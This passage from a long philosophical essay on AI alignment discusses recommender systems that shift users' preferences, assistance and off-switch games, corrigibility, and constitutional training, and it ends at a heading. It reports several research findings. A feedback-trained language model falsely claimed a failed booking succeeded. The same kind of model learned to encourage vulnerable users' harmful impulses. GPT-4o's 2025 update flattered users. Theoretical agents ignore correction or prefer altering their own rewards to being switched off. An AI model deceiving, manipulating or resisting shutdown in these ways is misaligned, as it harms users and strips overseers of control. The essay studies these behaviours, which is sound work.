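An engineer who adds the son's reaction to the score still assumes that the son's wishes stay the same while the system tries to satisfy them. According to step 4 of the five-step argument, they don't, because people adjust to the measure a system pursues. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that results from the system serving them. A system rewarded for satisfying someone over a long period can sometimes earn more reward by changing what satisfies them.

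### How a change of taste can raise the score

Suppose a news app chooses articles for Nadia, and its reward is her satisfaction with each session. She likes long reports from abroad, but the app has few good ones, so with her present tastes her satisfaction can reach only 0.6 a session. The app also has an endless supply of stories about celebrity quarrels. If it mixes these in for two sessions, her satisfaction drops to 0.3 in each, but she comes to like the stories, and her satisfaction can then reach 0.9 a session.

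| What the app does | Sessions 1–2 | Sessions 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her present tastes | 2 × 0.6 | 8 × 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Changes them, judged by her tastes at the time | 2 × 0.3 | 8 × 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Changes them, judged by her original tastes | 2 × 0.3 | 8 × 0.2 | 2.2 |

An algorithm that maximises her total satisfaction will change her tastes if it plans at least five sessions ahead, because over four sessions both policies total 2.4. Its score will not include the fall to 2.2.

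Goodhart's law usually concerns a measure that misses part of the goal. Here, the app could measure Nadia's satisfaction perfectly at every session and still change her preferences.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument about click-through, the share of recommended items that people click on. He pointed out that an algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by making people more predictable, as well as by finding out what they like. He suggested that this might push people towards extreme political views, since people who hold such views click more predictably.

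### Incentives that nobody wrote down

Whether an algorithm acts on such an incentive depends on how engineers train it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender trained only on the next click is not rewarded for changes whose benefits come later. The incentive still exists, but this training hides it from the recommender. They also showed that engineers can accidentally reveal the incentive to an algorithm.

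Their simplest test is a game in which an agent plays against its past self. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on its current reward should therefore defect, and under ordinary training the agents almost always did. The researchers then added a common technique that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that had been cooperating tended to score higher, so cooperation often spread, although the reward had not changed.

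Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. With the added technique, the recommenders' predictions improved sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. They had built the drift into the simulation by making every user more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first. The experiment therefore shows that a change in training can increase drift, not that real readers drift. They also tried rotating the recommenders among groups of users so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

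Plunkett described enframing as a system of production that can exist without anyone having planned it. Krueger and colleagues explain much more specifically how something like that could happen, since nobody in their experiments asked for users to change.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what such a change might cost. They simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to be shown, and compared recommenders that looked only one step ahead with others that planned for the long term:

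| Recommender | Score by users' tastes at the time | Score by their original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, penalised for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The penalised version also earned reward for items that users would have liked with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from seeing random items. It achieved about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less. The researchers had deliberately made some tastes more profitable than others, and they wrote that the extent of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

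### Which preferences should count

A penalty of this kind gives the original tastes some authority over the later ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any choice about which tastes to favor can be right in general. The standard model scores every step with one reward function, but theirs uses R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

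The instruction "maximise the person's reward" then no longer has a single meaning. If r_t(θ) is the score that the person in state θ would give to step t, the total could be any of these:

- Σ r_t(θ_t), which judges each step by the person's state at the time
- Σ r_t(θ_start), which judges every step by their state at the start
- Σ r_t(θ_end), which judges every step by their state at the end

For Nadia, the first formula gives 7.8 and the second 2.2.

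Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. He would now score being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he would score it at +100. If each step is scored by the preferences he has at that step, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats leaving him alone. The system should leave him alone if every step is scored by his initial preferences. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learned his preferences, this second method would have the system pull him back whenever he began to change his mind.

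Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | What they wanted before the change has no weight |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the system | The system cannot help them improve on these, and may still influence them badly |
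| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | The system is less capable and can still do harm, as clickbait does |
| One set that designers have chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, so that every possible self must be at least as well off as with no system | Often only inaction qualifies |

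They conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They class standard RLHF as close to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement resemble the first row.

The examples are tiny, and each shows only that one method can fail, so they do not rule out a ninth method that works. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But their examples assume that the system already knows all of a person's possible preferences and exactly how its actions would change them, so more preference data would not settle which self to serve. This comes closer than most of the earlier evidence to showing a failure that better data cannot remove, although the argument does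 not draw on Heidegger.

### What training on approval produces

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the incentive by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

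The false claim only deceives the user, but the question about the weather is an attempt to change what the user wants so that the failure no longer matters. The attempted shift is small, and the researchers had not asked for it.

In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their worst impulses, it learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

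Williams and colleagues admit that their simulated users do not represent real ones in every setting. The vulnerable 2% were also easy to spot, because the researchers had another model write them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They reply that a few real users with similar habits would be enough. That is plausible, but an experiment with simulated users could not show how real people change.

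OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

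Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. The case shows that training on approval can increase flattery, and that measuring approval can fail to detect it. It does not show that users' preferences changed, and users had only a few days with the new model.

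In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. That may help where the harm shows up later in people's ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which people click on and then resent. But a longer horizon also rewards the app for changing Nadia's tastes. If users come to like flattery, measuring their long-term satisfaction will not discourage it.

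### How much do real people change?

The evidence from people is weaker than the evidence from simulations. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites two large experiments on Facebook. In the first, changing which posts 689,003 users saw altered the emotions they expressed. In the second, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported feeling better. Neither isolates the effect in the ten-session example. In the first, the researchers chose the change and measured expressed emotions rather than preferences. In the second, people gave up their friends' posts, the advertisements and their time on the site along with the recommender.

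In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Compared with the other group, those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published a larger version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

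These results describe people's judgements and intentions just after one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer-lasting effects in a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Some regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot, and others with a neutral one. The flattered group preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice by a smaller margin than the neutral group did, with a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social life (5.51 against 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

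Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found even less change in opinion. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. The amount of flattery made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. The version that put accuracy first did make people more likely to lose some confidence in their views than the version with no special instructions, and they found it less respectful and less satisfying.

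Nadia's app gains only if her new tastes bring it more reward than her old ones did. None of these experiments followed that whole cycle, because nobody retrained the chatbots on the participants' changing responses. In the most relevant one, the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, but other measures, such as their mood after each conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly. When 500 other people tried three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose the flattering one, which means much of the demand for flattery exists before any system could create it. Step 4 therefore describes a real incentive and some small effects on people, but the evidence does not yet show a pattern of people remaking themselves to suit a reward.

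### Sour grapes and string quartets

Even a large change in preferences would not be objectionable in itself. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which a person forms without noticing, to fit what they can get. He used the idea to argue against theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since the society may have produced those wants. He distinguished adaptive preferences from those a person forms by deliberately training themselves to want less, as a Stoic might.

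By Elster's standard, Nadia's new taste is suspect because it grew without her noticing and fits what the app had in stock. Her case is also worse than the fox's in one respect, because the app's score rises when her taste changes, while nothing in the vineyard gains from the fox's change of mind. In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner replied to critics of adaptive preferences that many such preferences are rational, and that the test is whether the person endorses them. For example, someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love chess instead of climbing has not necessarily been fooled.

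A user's endorsement of the change is hard to use as a test because the system may have produced the endorsement too. Nadia might sincerely say she is glad to have stopped reading about wars, though her former self would have been appalled. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which the earlier self seems no more reliable a guide. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. To serve his later self instead, it would have to talk him out of what he most wants.

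We cannot choose between the earlier and later selves from the numbers alone. Suppose a music app gives Nadia two sessions of string quartets, which she finds hard going and rates at 0.3 each. She then comes to love them and rates each of the next eight sessions at 0.9, though her former self would have rated them at 0.2. The totals are again 7.8 by her ratings at the time and 2.2 by her former self's, but most people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that the figures in Bob's case can describe desirable influence if the story behind them is different.

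The difference between the two cases must therefore lie partly in how the change happened. Krueger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. That helps with the quarrels, which gave Nadia no reason to care less about wars. It helps less with an app that shows her only true articles but selects those that lead her towards whatever it can supply most easily, because she could dispute each article but not the selection unless she knew about it.

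Heidegger's account of the Rhine fits this case better than it fits most of the earlier examples, because what the app can supply has made Nadia's tastes what they are, as the power station made the river what it is. An app that only misjudged her tastes would still be adapting to her, but this one changes her tastes when that is easier than matching them. The account fits the quartets less well if the music app chose them because they are worth hearing, although its reward didn't measure whether they were.

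### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran respond by making the development of preferences part of what engineers control. They argue that preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and that people form them partly through interaction, including with technology. They even cite Heidegger on how tools direct attention. Since AI systems will shape preferences whatever anyone does, they propose five constraints on how a system may do so:

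1. Inner coherence: it should not set a person's layers of preference too much against each other.
2. Reflective endorsement: the person should not regret the course of events when looking back.
3. Bounded influence: it should not move their preferences too far or too fast.
4. Epistemic integrity: it should not increase factual errors that affect what they want.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

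Under the third constraint, engineers would estimate at each moment the distance between the person's preferences and those they would have had under some baseline, then limit both that distance and its sum over time. Suppose that without the app quarrels would make up 10% of what Nadia wants to read, and that the app raises this to 15%. If it stays there for ten sessions, the distances add up to 50 points. But the same sum would count a lasting love of quartets as more influence than a passing one. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. If a tutor would have changed Nadia's tastes just as much, the distance is zero. Choosing the baseline therefore involves much of the moral judgement.

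A Heideggerian would probably see this as a deeper form of ordering. Ordinary preference training adjusts a system's outputs to fit what people want. Kanwal and Tran propose that engineers model people's wants as a changing state, forecast them and keep them within set limits. In Heidegger's terms, the engineers would be regulating and securing human preferences.

One reply is that teachers and friends shape preferences too, often on purpose. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit, and they point to public health campaigns that try to make people want to stop smoking. A music teacher who never changed what pupils enjoyed would be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues also argue that refusing to model influence would not remove it, so the app would keep changing Nadia without anyone tracking the changes.

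This is a good answer to anyone who thinks shaping preferences is wrong in itself, but it does not show that the app resembles a teacher. A teacher who loves quartets wants pupils to hear something in them, and pupils can ask what it is, disagree or give up the lessons. Some teachers steer pupils towards whatever is easiest to teach, and people think less of them for it. The only reason for Nadia's app to steer her tastes is to make them easier to satisfy, because they affect its reward only through how well it can satisfy them.

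The Heideggerian objection also applies more to some of the five constraints than to others. A limit on how far the app may move Nadia restricts the app and leaves her to develop as she likes, but inner coherence has the system monitor how her own wants fit together. Suppose Maria takes on weekend work and feels torn about missing her visits to Tom. Kanwal and Tran would hope that the system helped her change the work to fit what she cares about more. But their formula measures only how much her layers of preference disagree, and the disagreement would disappear just as completely if she stopped caring about Tom.

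## Do assistance games and written constitutions avoid the problem?

Under Kanwal and Tran's constraints, engineers would still decide in advance what a system should secure. Two other approaches try to avoid this. In an assistance game, the machine is not given its objective and has to learn it from the person it serves. With a written constitution, developers describe good behaviour in ordinary language. If step 5 of the argument is right, neither will help much, because repairs that keep the form of optimisation inherit the faults described in steps 1 to 4.

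Step 5 can express either of two criticisms. One is that engineers give a system a fixed objective that they cannot state correctly. The other is that people go wrong as soon as they treat what matters to them as an objective for a system to maximise, even if the system could learn exactly what matters to them.

### A machine that does not know its objective

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gave three principles for designing machines:

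1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell had already helped to put these ideas into mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game between a person and a robot who both receive the same reward:

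R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the person's action and the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value θ might take. The robot does not adopt the person's desires. If it sees that people want coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Both players gain when the robot learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this might infer only that θ is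 between 0.5 and 1, guess 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she has little preference. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 3.2 from the robot's items and loses only 0.04 on her own.

This makes it easier to infer what a person wants, which behaviour alone does not settle, because the person is now trying to be understood. The robot still needs a correct idea of how people teach. The example also contains a mild form of step 4, since she made a staple only because a machine was watching.

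### Why a machine might let itself be switched off

A robot that maximises a fixed reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't earn reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the reward would remove this reason. The robot in the game can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait for permission.

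Suppose the condolence assistant has drafted a letter that mentions the father's hard last months and can send it on its own. It assigns a 0.6 probability that the writer would want the letter sent, in which case sending it is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that he would not, in which case sending it is worth −10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Send the letter | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
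| Discard it | 0 | 0 |
| Show it to a writer who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Show it to a writer who errs with probability e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e | 6 − 10e |

Showing the draft to a reliable writer is best because he will stop exactly the letters he would have regretted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is fully rational, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether its plan is good or bad, so no one has to program the robot to obey the switch.

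If the writer makes the wrong decision with probability e, showing him the draft is worth 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 from sending it only if e is below 0.4, which is the assistant's probability that the letter is unwanted. More generally, if the assistant gives a probability p that the writer wants the letter, sending it is worth 20p − 10 and showing it is worth 10p − 10e, so showing it is better only if e is less than 1 − p. The assistant therefore defers only if the writer is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it were 99% confident that the writer wanted the letter, it would not defer to a writer who made the wrong decision 2% of the time.

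Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and think it is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is safe but of little use. Their game is also limited in that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about θ elsewhere might disable the switch first and find out afterwards whether its plan was good.

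The assistant in this calculation treats the writer's refusal as evidence about θ, and would do without it if it had a better source. A friend who had drafted the letter for him would also show it to him, but mainly because it is his letter to send, and that reason would not weaken as the friend got better at predicting his answer. The Heideggerian reading is right that the mathematics leaves out the fact that the writer is making a decision when he says no.

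### Errors the person cannot correct

The theorem also assumes that the robot has a correct model of the things it is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when the model is wrong. In it, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

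If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, so the person tells the robot to stop. The faulty robot thinks the action is worth 54. It can learn only about θ from the instruction, and it prefers the risky action whichever value θ has, so it ignores the instruction even though it is uncertain about what the person wants and is trying to find out. This happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, the person can expect a loss whatever they say.

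If the robot is hard-coded to stop whenever the person tells it to, the expected value rises to 0.9. A faulty robot may still find a route that avoids the point where the person could stop it, and then the loss returns. Carey adds that a wrong starting probability for θ would cause similar trouble, and that an off switch is meant for cases where the designers have made a mistake elsewhere.

A robot can also be impossible to correct without any programming error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. Suppose the robot is 70% sure of the wrong shape. To build the right shape, the person has to put the next block at the side. Someone building the wrong shape could put it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone gives the side block a probability of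 1 under the right shape and 0.5 under the wrong one. After seeing the side block, its confidence in the right shape rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46. That is still below half, so it finishes the wrong shape. It would also do so if the person put the block on top. The same thing happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person is trying to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot can infer the intended shape from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this lets the person correct the robot in one step, whatever it initially believed.

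*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward, added up over time in the usual way, can meet all five of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. An agent that maximises what it receives would rather do this than be switched off and receive nothing. A robot in an assistance game might not do this, because its objective is the person's reward and not the number it records.

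Carey's example resembles Shakeri's point that Bayesian methods measure uncertainty within a framework but cannot assess the framework itself. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ but treats the formula containing it as fixed. Shakeri's point therefore has a practical consequence here, which engineers had already found without Heidegger. The hard-coded stop also partly treats an instruction as a decision, because the robot obeys the instruction without first working out what it implies about θ.

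### Assistance games in practice

For years researchers could solve only assistance games with at most about twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person could see the plan of the house. Each correct block earned a point and each wrong one lost a point.

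A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, since most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. In AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts the person's goal and next action, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan. It reduced the number of building actions a simulated person needed from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced the number only to 241. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this task.

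*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It describes an assistant called REVOIR that keeps several guesses, written as ordinary sentences, about what a user wants. Before acting, REVOIR estimates how much better it could do if it asked a question, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. In the letter example, showing the draft to a reliable writer raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so REVOIR would show it if interrupting him reduced that value by less than 4.

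In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more time to reason. Language models played the users in these tests, so they don't show how well REVOIR would do with people, who may answer vaguely or change their minds.

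*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) adds efficient methods for repeated interactions between a person and an assistant. Together these results show that assistance games are no longer only a theoretical alternative, though they work best where someone can check whether the assistant has helped.

### Whether there is a reward to discover

Assistance games make the AI uncertain about the reward function, but they still assume that one exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, without relying on Heidegger, that inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. When the task is to build something in Minecraft, this is true by construction because the plan exists before anyone lays a block, but people have no such plan for a friendship.

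Suppose Maria asks such an assistant to help her choose between the nursing job and the orchestra. Every possible θ gives each job a number, so either one job is better or they are equal. The assistant will therefore treat her hesitation as a lack of information and ask about pay, family and music. If she answers everything and still ranks neither job above the other, even after the orchestra offers more money, no value of θ fits her answers, and the assistant must treat some of them as mistakes. Making the assistant more uncertain about θ would not help, because every value it considered would still rank one job higher or make them equal.

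Researchers can design an assistant to allow for the possibility that a person cannot compare some options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to such options and to people who reason imperfectly. It finds that, with an imperfect person, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. An assistant that allowed for incomparable jobs could leave the decision to Maria because there was nothing further to find out.

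The criticism of fixed objectives therefore largely doesn't apply to assistance games, provided that what the person wants is among the possibilities the robot considers and, in the standard version, that θ stays the same while the robot is helping. The criticism of using any objective at all still applies, because every possible θ is an objective. This makes no practical difference to some tasks, such as building a Minecraft house, but it does to others, such as helping with Maria's careers or with a letter that is the writer's to send.

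### Turning written principles into scores

A constitution does not have to assume that a reward function exists. It can state that an assistant should be honest and that some decisions belong to the user, without specifying how much either is worth. How training uses these statements is less straightforward.

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Yuntao Bai, introduced constitutional AI in 2022. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as one of the leading techniques for encoding values. The original method had three steps:

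1. A model answers a request that invites a harmful reply. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model writes two answers to another request. A model acting as judge reads a principle and gives a probability that each answer fits it better.
3. Engineers train a reward model on these probabilities, and reinforcement learning continues much as in RLHF.

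Suppose the principle is "Choose the more compassionate letter", and the judge gives the gentler of two letters a probability of 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a gap of about 1.39 between the letters' scores. The reward model trains on the 0.8 but does not receive the principle as input. The Heideggerian reply is that a sentence about compassion has become a number to increase.

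Scoring can also change what a principle means. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company's current constitution includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. The ban is absolute, whereas a score only makes helping a certain number of points worse than refusing. If a judge gave refusal a probability of 0.99, for example, refusing would score about 4.6 points higher than helping. A system that was equally likely to help or refuse before training would then still help 1% of the time afterward if the penalty coefficient β were 1, but almost never if β were 0.1. Engineers can therefore get as close to an absolute ban as they like in the situations they grade, but the training only approximates the written ban.

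### Judgement instead of rules

The two best-known documents of this kind now rely more on judgement than on detailed instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes giving a model clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating good judgement in it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving away from a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, towards explaining its reasons. A spokesperson told the magazine that models need to "understand why we want them to behave in certain ways", and contrasted this with "just specifying what we want them to do". The second phrase is close to how a Heideggerian might describe value specification.

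Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the 84-page constitution is written primarily for Claude itself and discusses the rationale for the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Giving reasons is meant to solve a problem Dreyfus would have recognised. The rule "Leave out painful details", for example, fails the son who nursed his father. If the constitution also explains that such details can hurt a reader who is not ready for them, a model might work out that the son's case is different.

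OpenAI revised its own document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it, the revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style and is built around five values:

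- faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation of the others
- minimising harm
- honesty and transparency
- human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves
- care

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the revision may be a smaller change than it sounds.

Heidegger would have objected to any list of values, and this one includes care, which Shakeri thinks no model can have in Heidegger's sense. OpenAI uses "care" to mean attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A model could do all of this with nothing at stake for itself. An advantage of OpenAI's definition is that people can check whether a model meets it. Someone who holds Shakeri's view could reply that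 this makes it a standard of conduct, which doesn't settle whether a model can care.

### What is left once training ends

According to Azar, Anthropic uses its constitution both to rank responses and to produce synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. Ranking fits step 1 because it puts answers in order, but training on text fits less well. If engineers train a model to continue discussions of why honesty matters, they minimise its errors in predicting words, but nobody has to rank anything by how good it is. This is still optimisation, which for Shakeri would be enough to keep it within enframing, but the engineers are no longer optimising a measure of honesty.

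A more general answer to the charge that the text comes back as a score is that the score is a temporary aid to training. A nursing student may first learn to comfort patients while an examiner gives marks, but years later the nurse sits with a patient because the patient is frightened. Similarly, a reward model is normally not running when a finished assistant writes a letter. Training used a score to produce the assistant, but that doesn't mean the assistant is pursuing the score. It may respond to the reasons in the text, at least in the sense that its behaviour changes when those reasons no longer apply.

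The comparison also shows a risk, since some students learn only how to please examiners. Something similar happened with Mythos 5.1, which picked up habits from faulty practice environments even though Anthropic was also training it to fit a constitution that prescribes honesty. Training on a score can evidently instill habits that last after engineers stop using the score, and those habits need not match the constitution.

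Engineers could test which has happened. A company could train its assistant on the principle about painful details, together with the reason for it, but only on letters to distant relatives. If the assistant had merely learned what scores well, it would leave the details out of the letter to the son too, but if it responded to the reason, it would include them or ask the writer about them. The company could then train a second assistant on the same letters with a different reason, for example that the family may read the letter aloud to children, and see whether it treats the son's letter differently. A positive result would show that the sentences in the document made a difference that the scores alone did not, though it would not prove that the assistant has reasons in the way a person does.

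Most of the available evidence falls short of this. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes how OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Model Spec, using routine and difficult scenarios and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, and early results showed an improvement. For the new version, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document and is exploring new training methods to instil its principles. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Spec because several considerations point to the same answer, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. They would also make poor test cases, since a model could give the right answer without responding to any particular value.

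Gray Swan found low cheating rates for the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models, but this is only indirect evidence. The rates could be low because of the documents or because the companies graded cheating more carefully.

The criticism of fixed objectives is therefore weak against the documents themselves, which leave room for judgement and are regularly revised by the companies. It is stronger against a reward model that engineers train using one version of a document and then freeze. The criticism of using any objective at all applies to the ranking of responses. Whether it also applies to the finished assistant depends on what the assistant learned from being ranked, and Heidegger's definitions cannot settle that in advance. Step 5 is too strong here because it infers a fault in the assistant from the form of its training.

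Unlike the off-switch calculation, a written document can also give the writer authority over his letter that does not depend on how often he is right. The Model Spec does this through a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. As Newsroom America explains, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In the off-switch game, an assistant that is 99% sure would overrule a writer who errs 2% of the time. An assistant that followed the chain of command would leave the letter unsent if he told it to, however sure it was that he would regret it. Developers could test whether training has produced such an assistant by giving it cases in which it is confident and the user disagrees.

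## Borgmann's device paradigm and AI assistants

Most of the criticisms so far describe ways a system can go wrong. They would not apply to an assistant that gives people what they ask for, never games a score and leaves their wishes unchanged. The philosopher Albert Borgmann (1937–2023) would still have objected to such an assistant, because he was mainly concerned with technology that works.

Borgmann came from Freiburg, where Heidegger had taught, and spent five decades at the University of Montana. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he credited Heidegger with showing him "the problem that needed attention".

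### The stove and the central heating

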